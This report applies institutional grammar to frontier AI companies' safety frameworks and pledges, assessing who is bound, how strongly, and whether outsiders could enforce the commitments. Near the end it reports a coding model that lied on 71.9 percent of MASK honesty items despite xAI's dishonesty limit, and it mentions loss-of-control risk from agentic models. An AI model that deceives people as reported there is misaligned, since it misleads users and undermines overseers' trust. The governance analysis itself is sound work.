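# Coding frontier AI safety commitments with institutional grammar to judge enforceability

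## What the commitments are and how institutional grammar reads them

A frontier AI safety commitment is a public statement by a company that builds the most capable AI models about how it will keep them from causing severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Some commitments are pledges, short texts that several companies sign together, usually at a government's request. Others are part of safety frameworks, longer documents in which one company describes how it will test its models and respond to the results. Institutional grammar is a method from political science for breaking such statements down into who must act, what they must do, how strongly they are obliged to do it, under what conditions, and what happens if they do not.

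Institutional grammar helps show what a company has bound itself to when it writes that it will not release a dangerous model without safeguards, which ordinary reading tends to leave unclear. OpenAI writes in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that it and its staff "do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until they have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Most readers would take this for a ban, though the sentence contains no "must" or "shall" and states no consequence for deploying the model anyway. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the same version, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

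### Pledges and frameworks since 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The eight commitments vary considerably in strength. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit to publish a report for every significant new public model within scope, but only to "work toward" sharing information on risks and to "prioritize" research on harms to society. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than anything on the market at the time. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as "only a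 first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted that some of the pledges called for outside oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

Individual companies began publishing their own frameworks the same year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company has declared that a certain kind of model is unsafe without certain protections, it has a reason to get those protections ready in time.

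The United Kingdom and South Korea then took up the idea, announcing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed. The document archive AGORA holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. The text describes these commitments as voluntary.

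Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The documents go by different names, and companies keep revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Their legal status has changed less. In February, Anthropic (2026) still described its policy as "the voluntary framework we use", and the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

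Other assessments of these documents have looked at how good the risk management is. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects complaints from several groups of researchers, including that the policies are too vague and too hard to check from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks, making 65 separate judgements per company, or 780 in total. Coding the grammar is narrower because it records only what a company has undertaken to do about a safeguard, not whether the safeguard is wise.

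### If-then commitments and capability thresholds

Most frameworks share a conditional form, which Karnofsky set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment, or development itself, until they are. Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who think they will never arrive can agree to the same commitment, since the second group expects to do little more than run some tests.

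In Karnofsky's example, a model can coach a malicious person, step by step, until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer under the commitment may deploy such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

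Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" half a tripwire, and most companies call it a capability threshold. Finding out whether a model has reached one is difficult because nobody can run the direct experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they could build the weapon. Developers mostly set the model easier tasks, such as biology and chemistry questions. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be able to stand in for an expert adviser. A good result is weaker evidence, since the real task is harder and the model may have memorised similar questions. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the threshold is near.

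Companies have already had to apply these thresholds to real models. OpenAI reports that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out extra safeguards, testing and security controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its framework calls for safeguards at that level while the model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

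The form is common but not universal. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Magic has thresholds but no condition for halting deployment, and Naver has a condition for halting deployment but no thresholds, so eight frameworks have both.

### The five components

In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed that the rules, norms and habits that structure social life share a syntax. Its unit is the institutional statement, a spoken, written or tacit statement of what an actor must, may, must not or does do in given conditions. A sentence may contain several such statements, and a single statement may also span several sentences. Each statement has up to five components, abbreviated ADICO (the I comes from the second letter of "aim"). An example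 is "Drivers must stop when the light facing them is red, or else a police officer will give them a ticket".

| Component | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The actor to whom the statement applies | Drivers |
| Deontic | The word that requires, permits or forbids | must |
| Aim | The action or outcome concerned | stop |
| Condition | When, where or how the statement applies | when the light facing them is red |
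| Or else | The consequence for an actor who does not comply | a police officer will give them a ticket |

Ostrom (2005), in a later version of the scheme she wrote with Crawford, adds conventions for incomplete statements. If a statement names no actor, the analyst assumes it applies to every member of the group. If it gives no condition, the analyst assumes it applies at all times and in all places the statement covers. The aim must be something the actor can both do and avoid doing, since it makes no sense to oblige people to do what they cannot help.

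With those defaults, only the deontic and the "or else" can be missing, and they determine the type of statement. The red-light sentence has all five components and is a rule. Without the ticket, "drivers must stop when the light is red" is a norm. Without the "must" as well, it is a strategy, "drivers stop when the light is red", which describes what sensible people do without obliging anyone. Ostrom's example of a norm is a notice on an office microwave telling users to clean up their mess, and her example of a strategy is the convention that whoever placed a phone call rings back when the line drops.

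The "or else" is the hardest component to identify, because writing down a threat is not enough to create one. For a traffic ticket to count, Ostrom requires that a collective decision fixed the penalty, that another rule or norm backs the threat by changing what somebody may or must do, and that somebody is responsible for watching for violations. Traffic law meets these requirements because a legislature set the fine, a statute lets officers impose it only on drivers who have run the light, and police patrol the roads. The statement about what officers may do is itself an institutional statement, with its own attribute, deontic and aim, and analysts call linking the two statements "nesting". Rules can meet these requirements without a state. Villagers who fine the owner of any animal that tramples the irrigation channels have a full rule if they have also agreed who checks and who collects.

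Some scholars doubt the distinction between norms and rules. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a different work from *A Grammar of Institutions*, argues that outside routine behaviour one can always assume some "or else". For example, a person who ignores the microwave notice will get disapproving looks from colleagues. Ostrom accepts that every action has consequences, but in a passage quoted by Watkins and Westphal in *People Don’t Talk in Institutional Statements* (2015), she defines an "or else" as a consequence that would not have occurred unless the rule existed and somebody enforced it. A driver who runs a red light risks a collision whether or not there is a traffic code, so the collision is not part of the rule. Disapproval is harder to classify. Watkins and Westphal treat guilt and shame as the usual sanctions for norms, but they allow that organised shunning in some religious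 communities can amount to an "or else". By Ostrom's tests, bad press for an AI company that breaks a promise would normally not qualify, because nobody decided on it beforehand and nobody has the job of delivering it.

In OpenAI's sentence about High-capability models, the attribute is OpenAI, the aim is to deploy, and the conditions are that the model has reached the threshold and that the company has not yet sufficiently minimized the risks. The sentence has no explicit deontic. It is a strategy if coded literally, and a norm if the analyst reads "do not" in a document of commitments as "must not". It is not a rule under either reading, because it has no "or else".

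### Statements that direct and statements that define

The statements discussed so far are regulative, meaning that they direct somebody's conduct. Much of a framework consists of constitutive statements, which define things instead. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023), in *The Institutional Grammar*, illustrate the difference with two examples adapted from New York's rules on its water supply. In the regulative one, owners of wastewater plants shall submit a maintenance plan within a year, or else the department will suspend the plant's licence. The constitutive one is a definition, which nobody can disobey: "effluent" means water that flows out from a treatment process. A revised version of the grammar gives constitutive statements their own components: the thing defined ("effluent"), the defining function ("means") and the properties that make the thing what it is ("water that flows out from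 a treatment process").

The boundary is not always clear. Ostrom observes that a "may" sometimes creates the action it permits, since voting does not exist until some rule allows people to vote.

Frameworks rely heavily on constitutive statements, because each threshold needs a definition before it can trigger anything. OpenAI defines High thresholds as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". That definition determines which models its deployment undertaking covers. If the company narrowed the definition, the undertaking would cover fewer models with no change to its own wording. An analyst who collected only sentences containing "will" or "must" would miss the change.

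### Specific, legally binding, enforceable, complied with

Debate about AI commitments often confuses several properties, though a commitment can have one without the others. A commitment is specific if observers with the same information would agree on whether the company had met it. The British government has asked for thresholds of this kind. Pistillo gives an example that falls short: OpenAI's first framework depended on the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about what that covers. A commitment is legally binding if the law requires the company to keep it. California, for example, now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Whether a company has complied depends on its conduct, so it can't be determined from the text alone.

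In the rest of this report, a commitment is enforceable if someone other than the company can establish a breach and impose a consequence.

The Seoul deadline met only half of the definition of enforceable, because anyone could establish a breach online but no one had the power to do more than make it known. It called for a published framework on severe risks by the summit in France, which is about as specific as such undertakings get, but it was voluntary. Ten of the sixteen original signatories are among METR's twelve. Of the other six, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published no framework, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

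In the last of the White House commitments, by contrast, the companies agreed to support the development of frontier AI that can help with problems such as climate change and cancer. This is an aspiration, because an AI company can hardly fail to do it and no observable conduct would clearly breach it. Perfect compliance with such a commitment is very little evidence of restraint. Companies may comply less often with a demanding commitment. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judged it "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice.

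A statement can also be a rule in Crawford and Ostrom's sense without being enforceable by anyone outside the organisation that made it. Private organisations can make full rules for their own members. For example, an AI company could decide that any engineer who removed a model's safeguards without approval would lose their job, and have a security team check. That statement would have all five components and pass Ostrom's tests. It would bind the engineer, but if the chief executive approved the removal, nobody outside the company could do anything about it.

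## Who is bound, and how strongly

The attribute determines whose conduct could breach a commitment, and the deontic determines whether that conduct would be a breach. Companies assign duties to "we", to a named officer or to nobody, and they write that they will act, aim to act or may consider acting.

### Who could be in breach

Most sentences in a safety framework have "we" as their subject. "We" makes the company answerable as a whole, which suits outsiders who deal with the company rather than its departments, but it can leave unclear which company is bound. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a GovAI team member, observes that the framework refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind", the group's AI laboratory. If a product team elsewhere in Google released a dangerous model, it would breach the framework if "we" means Google,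 but not if "we" means only the laboratory.

Pledges use the word "signatories", which applies to each company separately. The list of signatories is public, so METR could name the Seoul signatories that had published no framework. If the pledge had said that "the industry" would publish frameworks, each company could have said the responsibility lay with the others.

When a commitment names an officer, an investigator knows whose actions to check first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change between versions, quotes a clause from version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy that covers models whose full safeguards are not ready. "The CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer may approve" interim safeguards that give the same level of assurance. Using interim safeguards without both approvals would break the policy, and anyone with access to the records could easily establish that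 an approval was missing. But the word "may" means that neither person is obliged to approve anything. Under a clause in version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer "may in their discretion determine" that a model needs a full assessment, so the officer could not breach that clause by acting or by failing to act.

The passive voice can leave out who must act. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, states that important updates to a safety case (a reasoned argument that a model's risks are acceptably low) "will be submitted to the appropriate governance function for review", without naming who must submit them. By default the duty falls on the company, but a reader cannot tell which employee failed if nobody submits them.

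Analysts also disagree more about passive sentences that leave the actor unstated. In *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis*, Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues (2010) applied the grammar to two American laws. Their coders agreed on the attribute, the actor a rule applies to, 94 percent of the time in a Georgia abortion law but only 70 percent of the time in a federal transport law, which had more of these sentences. Some of the disagreement was about whether a duty fell on a whole planning organisation or on the policy board inside it, which is similar to the doubt about Google and its laboratory.

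Coding passive sentences with the actor recorded as missing loses less information than leaving them out. Under Zhu's codebook, a sentence counts as a commitment only if its grammatical subject is the company or a named role inside it. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many of Google DeepMind's duties. One of the codebook's own worked examples also breaks the rule, because the subject of "The safety case will be updated through red-teaming" is a safety case. (Red-teaming means having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.)

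### Google DeepMind's three councils

Google DeepMind (2025) named three internal bodies in version 2.0 of its framework: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), came out seven months later and mentions none of them, and neither does version 3.1. Both later versions refer instead to "the appropriate governance function" without defining it, although version 3.1 has a glossary. Zhu codes the change as a weakening.

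The old wording was looser than that suggests. It named the three councils in a sentence about response plans, which Google DeepMind draws up when tests suggest that a model may be nearing a capability threshold. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the three councils, joined by "and/or", would review and approve each plan, so approval by one council, or by a body not on the list, would have been enough. Under Zhu's codebook, a list after "such as" is illustrative, and dropping an illustration is not a material change. The three councils were also never named as the bodies that decide whether to release a model that has reached a threshold. Version 2.0 already left that decision to "the appropriate corporate governance body".

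The revision did remove two firmer duties. One required somebody to approve the response plan, and it has no counterpart in version 3.0. The other fell on the AGI Safety Council alone, which "will periodically review" how the company was implementing the framework. Because that sentence named a definite body without "such as", an outsider who learned that the council had never held such a review could have shown a breach. Version 3.0 partly replaces this duty by having the company assess its own adherence at least once a year and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the assessment, which makes the timing more definite but leaves the reviewer less clear. Zhu's verdict of weakening therefore seems right, though mostly because of these two duties rather than the three names.

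The vaguer phrase has some merit, because companies reorganise and a framework that names committees can soon be out of date. In an April 2025 post, Google DeepMind (2025) said that its AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks and makes recommendations. A year later, Google (2026) described different bodies in its report on responsible AI: a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council that includes board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The phrase therefore evidently refers to some real body.

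The framework does not tie the release decision to the Launch Review forum. Google could give that decision to a single executive, and "the appropriate governance function" would still describe the arrangement. Version 3.1 adds a governance section in which Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but the section names no office or committee. The GovAI reviewer complains that it leaves out who can block a deployment. Google is answerable for a bad release under every version, but outsiders can no longer check whether a particular council did its job.

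### From "must" to "may consider"

Zhu's codebook ranks the wording of commitments on four levels. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has examples of all four. In the examples, "CCL" stands for critical capability level, the company's name for a capability threshold.

| Rung | Wording | Example | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | must, will, commit to, or a practice stated in the present tense | "we will assess the proximity of the model to the CCL" | Leaving the model unassessed |
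| 2 | intend to, aim to, expect to | "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | Never having meant to share it |
| 3 | may, could, consider | "We may also consider disclosing information to other external organizations" | Nothing |
| 4 | recommend, encourage | "We recommend a security level for each CCL" | Nothing the company itself does |

Most of the loss in enforceability comes between the first rung and the second, because "aim to" makes a breach depend on the company's state of mind. If a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public and Google DeepMind told no government, the company could reply that it had aimed to share the information and then judged that sharing would not help. An outsider would need internal documents to show otherwise. For this reason, many second-rung statements are close to aspirations.

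"May" is harder to place because the grammar treats it as a separate deontic, a permission, rather than a weak "must". Permission changes little unless the act was previously forbidden, and nobody had forbidden Google DeepMind to talk to outside organisations. A company's "may" has an effect when it makes an exception to a duty, as in Anthropic's clause on interim safeguards, or replaces one. For example, in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the safety case "will be updated" after a model's release, but in version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Leaving a safety case untouched for two years would have breached the earlier commitment but would not necessarily breach the later one.

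The weakest commitments usually also name a different actor. Google DeepMind recommends security levels that "the field of frontier AI should apply", so the recommendation applies to every developer. For its own models, Google DeepMind may accept a different level if it judges the security adequate. A reader who skims the table of recommended levels could easily mistake it for a list of the company's own duties.

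The ladder measures only the strength of the wording, and a commitment can become much weaker without moving down it. Zhu quotes version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company wrote "we commit to pause" scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could not meet its safety procedures. In the corresponding passage of version 2.0, Anthropic says it "will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Both commitments are on the top rung, but they differ in their aim, and acting promptly does not require a pause. According to Zhu, coding strength alone would miss most of the material changes in the frameworks studied.

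### "Shall" in a statute and "will" in a framework

Coding a statute is easier because the people who write it are not the people it binds. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines what kinds of logic a computer would need to reason about the EU's main law on AI. The Act uses "shall" for obligations, "shall not" for prohibitions, and "may" or "empowered to" for permissions. These words clearly set rules rather than predict behavior. For example, an importer with good reason to think that a high-risk AI system violates the Act "shall not place the system on the market" until the system conforms.

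Even in the Act, the deontic is not used entirely consistently. Lawniczak and Benzmüller note that "shall" in legislation sometimes creates or declares something instead of obliging anyone, though they find that it mainly expresses obligation in the Act. Some obligations also lack a suitable actor. The Act states that "High-risk AI systems shall comply" with its requirements, but a software system cannot owe a duty. Lawniczak and Benzmüller distinguish such general obligations from "agentive" ones, which apply to a particular kind of actor. For example, providers of high-risk systems "shall" have a quality management system.

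The distinction affects the choice of logic. Standard deontic logic can express that something ought to be the case but not who ought to bring it about, so Lawniczak and Benzmüller look to logics of agency. Standard deontic logic also produces contradictions when one duty arises from the breach of another, so such duties need a logic with conditional obligations. Using a proof assistant, a program that checks formal reasoning, they encoded the Act's list of banned practices and some of its duties that arise on breach. The program's automated tools drew correct conclusions from both.

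Google DeepMind's "the safety case will be updated" and the Act's sentence about high-risk systems both describe a desired state of affairs without naming an actor. Another article of the Act names the actor: a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. No other sentence in Google DeepMind's framework assigns the updating to anyone in particular.

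A company's "will" is also hard to interpret, because a company writing about itself may be making a promise, making a forecast or describing what it already does. All three uses occur in version 3.1. "We will assess the proximity of the model to the CCL" reads as a promise. "Central to most response plans will be the application of the mitigations" is a forecast of what future plans will usually contain. Google DeepMind also writes that it "will use various processes" to evaluate safeguards, and then describes a practice already under way, in which Google's security infrastructure "is subject to penetration testing".

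If events differ from what a company said "will" happen, the company has broken a promise, made a poor forecast or given a false description, depending on what the sentence meant. Only a broken promise breaches an obligation. One rough test is to replace "will" with "promise to". The sentence about assessing a model keeps its meaning, but the sentence about response plans becomes something the company plainly did not mean. "Commit to" needs no test, because a company that publishes "we commit to" has made a commitment. The test is least useful for whole documents written as accounts of current practice, such as Google DeepMind's, which introduces its protocols as "our current understanding and approach".

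### One sentence under three conventions

Analysts treat unclear deontics differently. Basurto and colleagues report that Crawford and Ostrom require the deontic to be explicit, but they depart from this rule because lawmakers often write "shall" once and apply it to a list of provisions that follows. The transport law, for instance, says that a planning organisation "shall be designated" for each large urban area, then gives two ways of doing so on separate lines, and the opening "shall" applies to both. Zhu goes further and ranks a practice stated in the present tense at the highest level, equal to "must", on the ground that companies use the present tense in policy documents to express standing commitments.

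Google DeepMind's central safeguard against a reckless release shows why this choice matters. In version 3.1 of its framework, a model's external deployments "take place only after the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The aim is to deploy a model outside the company, and the condition is that the risk has been found acceptable. The statement doesn't name an attribute, the actor it applies to, so the company is the default. It also has no word that requires, permits or forbids deployment.

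The sentence is a strategy under Crawford and Ostrom's convention but probably a norm under Basurto and colleagues'. It is the second item in a numbered list, which Google DeepMind introduces by writing that the process "will be applied" to models that reach a threshold. If that "will" expresses an obligation, it also applies to the item, as "shall" does in the transport law. If it only describes the company's procedure, the item has no deontic and is a strategy under both conventions.

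Zhu's codebook does not sort statements into rules, norms and strategies. A coder using it would place this statement at the top level, provided they overlooked that its subject is "external deployments" and not the company. At that level the statement is a norm. It is not a rule under any of the three conventions, because it has no "or else".

The choice also affects comparisons between versions. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it would "intend to evaluate" its most powerful models regularly. In version 3.0, it wrote "We conduct a risk assessment" before describing when the assessment happens. The newer verb is one rung higher on Zhu's ladder. But if coders require an explicit deontic, both sentences are strategies and equally strong.

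"Should" causes a similar problem. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the effectiveness of its safeguards "should be reviewed periodically". Crawford and Ostrom treat "should" as weaker than "must", Basurto and colleagues treat the two as equal, and Zhu's ladder does not include "should".

Basurto and colleagues warn that accepting implicit deontics can produce too many norms and too few strategies, and the warning applies even more to Zhu's treatment of the present tense. Requiring an explicit deontic causes the opposite error in company documents, because it puts a condition on releasing dangerous models in the same class as an office habit. An analyst can limit these errors by accepting implicit deontics but marking them separately, so that readers who prefer the stricter convention can exclude them from the count.

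### Whether a company can bind itself

Some readers will object that even an explicit "will" creates no obligation when a company addresses it to itself, because the company can lift any duty it imposes on itself. Importers have a duty under the AI Act because they cannot repeal the Act, whereas a company can rewrite its framework as soon as a commitment becomes inconvenient. Google DeepMind acknowledges this in version 3.1 of its framework: "We may change our approach over time". On this view, a framework is a published plan, and every "will" statement in it is a strategy.

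The objection is right about private resolutions, since someone who decides to run every morning can decide not to without wronging anybody. A promise also comes from the person it binds, but the duty depends on its having been made to someone else. A borrower who promises to repay a loan chooses the words, but the lender is entitled to the money, and only the lender can release the borrower. So a commitment people write about themselves can still be an obligation, provided they make it to someone else.

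Pledges meet that condition more clearly than frameworks do. The two governments behind the Seoul commitments could reasonably complain if a signatory broke its commitment. A company addresses its framework to whoever reads it. Customers, employees and officials may rely on the framework, but no one in particular accepted it, and it is unclear who could release the company from it.

The right to revise weakens such a promise without cancelling it. A company that releases a model in March in violation of its March framework has broken its promise, even if the April version would have allowed the release. This argument depends on people learning of the revision, and Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions fail to identify many changes.

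The reply from promising therefore supports coding "we will" and "we commit to" as norms when they concern conduct that the company controls. It gives less support to ranking present-tense statements as equally strong. A company that writes "we conduct" assessments describes what it does now, and readers can call the statement false if it does not conduct them. Whether the company has also promised to continue next year depends on the rest of the document.

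## What must be done, and what triggers the duty

A commitment with a clear actor and a firm "will" can still leave a company free to do as it likes. The company may be the only judge of whether it has done what it promised (the aim) or whether its duty to act has been triggered (the condition).

### Actions that an outsider can check

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about each major deployment, including the scope of its testing and its reasons for deploying. Anyone can check whether the information has appeared, but OpenAI sets no deadline, so a late report would not clearly be a breach. OpenAI also promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High-capability model, and no public record can show whether it has done so. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic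 damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no figure for how likely such harm may remain once the safeguards are in place. Two experts could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether OpenAI had kept this promise.

Google DeepMind promises a similar outcome in version 3.1 of its framework. It will consider its safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". It concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it weighs safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". What counts as acceptable may therefore depend partly on how much the safeguards would slow innovation, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

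Many other duties require a definite action that outsiders can't observe. Google DeepMind, for example, writes that it assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. An auditor with access to the records could quickly find out whether it did, but the public depends on what the company chooses to publish.

An easily checked action may be worth little. A company can publish a poor report on time, and the public cares more about the risk than the report. The most useful clauses tie a checkable action to the outcome, for example by requiring the company to publish its reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

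### Switching a duty on and saying how to perform it

Crawford and Ostrom's grammar puts every "when, where or how" into a single component. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2022) divides that component into activation conditions and execution constraints. An activation condition is a setting or event that brings the rest of the statement into force, while an execution constraint qualifies the action once the statement is in force. In the codebook's example, "At 8am, farmers may begin selling their goods at the farmer's market", "At 8am" is the activation condition and "at the farmer's market" is the execution constraint.

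A requirement about how often a duty must be performed can look like a condition that triggers it. If farmers must take an inventory "daily", the duty is always in force and "daily" sets how often they must perform it. But the market's close triggers the duty if they must take the inventory "at the close of market each day".

Google DeepMind's framework has both activation conditions and execution constraints. "When a model reaches an alert threshold for a CCL" is the activation condition for the company's promise to assess how close the model has come to that critical capability level (CCL). The alert threshold is an early warning that comes before the level itself, and until a model reaches it, the company has no duty to make that assessment. The framework also "will be reviewed at least once a year", where "at least once a year" is an execution constraint on a duty that always applies.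 In the same sentence, the company promises earlier reviews if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been materially undermined, which is another activation condition.

An activation condition determines whether a company has a duty at all, while an execution constraint helps an outsider judge whether the company did that duty properly. A company that wants to avoid a duty therefore gains more by disputing the activation condition than the execution constraint.

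A condition can also contain a whole statement with its own actor. Frantz and Siddiki give the example of an official who may sanction someone if the official believes that the person has committed a violation. Google DeepMind's central safeguard has the same structure, since it allows a model's release only after a governance body "determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The body's decision satisfies the condition, so if the body decides wrongly but in good faith, the company has released a dangerous model without breaching that sentence.

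### Four tests for a trigger

Four questions help show how much a trigger binds a company:

- Can outsiders observe whether the triggering event has happened?
- Does the company state a method for measuring it?
- Who decides that it has happened?
- Can anyone waive the duty once the trigger is met?

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research does badly on most of them. The threshold marks the point at which models speed up the development of AI itself. Version 2.0 applied it to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Since version 3.0, the threshold has covered only a model that "has been used" in this way, and the comparison is with "historical rates". Zhu codes the change as a weakening because the threshold no longer includes a number, and points out that Google DeepMind's announcement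 described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Losing the number arguably matters least, because it was only an example and Google DeepMind had not said how to measure the speed of AI progress, so it was unclear what had to double. Dropping the dates matters more, because "historical rates" could include recent years in which AI had already sped up the work. Dropping "can" also matters, because the threshold is now met only after the acceleration has happened. A model that could double the pace of research but had not yet done so would have reached the old threshold but not the new one. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds may give some earlier warning.

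### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some conditions relax a duty rather than trigger one. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's post announcing the new framework, refers to a rival that "releases" such a system. The framework's clause also covers a rival that only develops one, which would be much harder for outsiders to confirm.

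Google DeepMind has no separate clause of this kind. In version 3.1, it considers other companies' models when judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, releasing its own adds little risk. Google DeepMind added this factor to its release decisions in version 3.0, but it could already adjust its recommended security levels by comparison with other models. For that adjustment, its example in version 2.0 was a model no more capable than others that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 drops this condition and instead makes the comparison with models "that have weaker security applied".

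| Test | Google DeepMind's research threshold | OpenAI's competitor clause | Google DeepMind's marginal-risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable? | Only if the company publishes evidence about its own research | Partly, since a release is public but safeguards often are not | Partly, for the same reason |
| Stated method? | No, though the company "may use" information about its own progress as well as evaluations | No, only that OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the facts | No, it is one of several factors to weigh |
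| Who decides? | Google DeepMind | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Can it be waived? | Partly, since low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers, may skip the assessment | The clause is itself a conditional waiver | It is a reason for leniency with no conditions attached |

OpenAI's clause on rivals is the stronger of the two because it requires an announcement, and outsiders could detect a failure to make one. If a leak revealed that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards under the clause without announcing it, that would be a breach. But OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about their safeguards. A rival's weak safeguards could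 therefore help a model pass the ordinary review with no announcement.

Competitor clauses rest on the argument that one company's restraint achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available without safeguards. Google DeepMind writes that its mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. But companies could use one another as an excuse. If two companies may each lower their safeguards to the other's level, each reduction can justify the next. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards above its rival's would prevent this if both companies had it, because the less careful company could never use the more careful one as an excuse. Google DeepMind's provision has no such requirement. It also applies to each release separately, so several companies could each add a small risk that together became a large one.

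### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI came closer than most to writing a trigger that passes all four tests. Gallagher describes what followed in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies and often criticises them. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents.

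The trigger worked, since the dispute was over which models the limit covered and not over the score. Zhu quotes the limit from the December 2025 version, where xAI's criterion "for system deployment" is a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". That sentence makes no exception for coding models. Under the grammar's default for missing conditions, the limit applies to them too, so xAI's reading adds a condition. The December text came after the release, so it cannot settle what xAI had promised in August. Still, if xAI thought coding models were exempt, it had a good opportunity to say so when it revised the text four months after the dispute.

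xAI may have had a point about the benchmark, which could be a poor guide to the dangers of a model that mostly writes code. That would be a reason to exempt coding models in advance and set a different test for them. It is a weak reason to discover an exemption after a model has failed.

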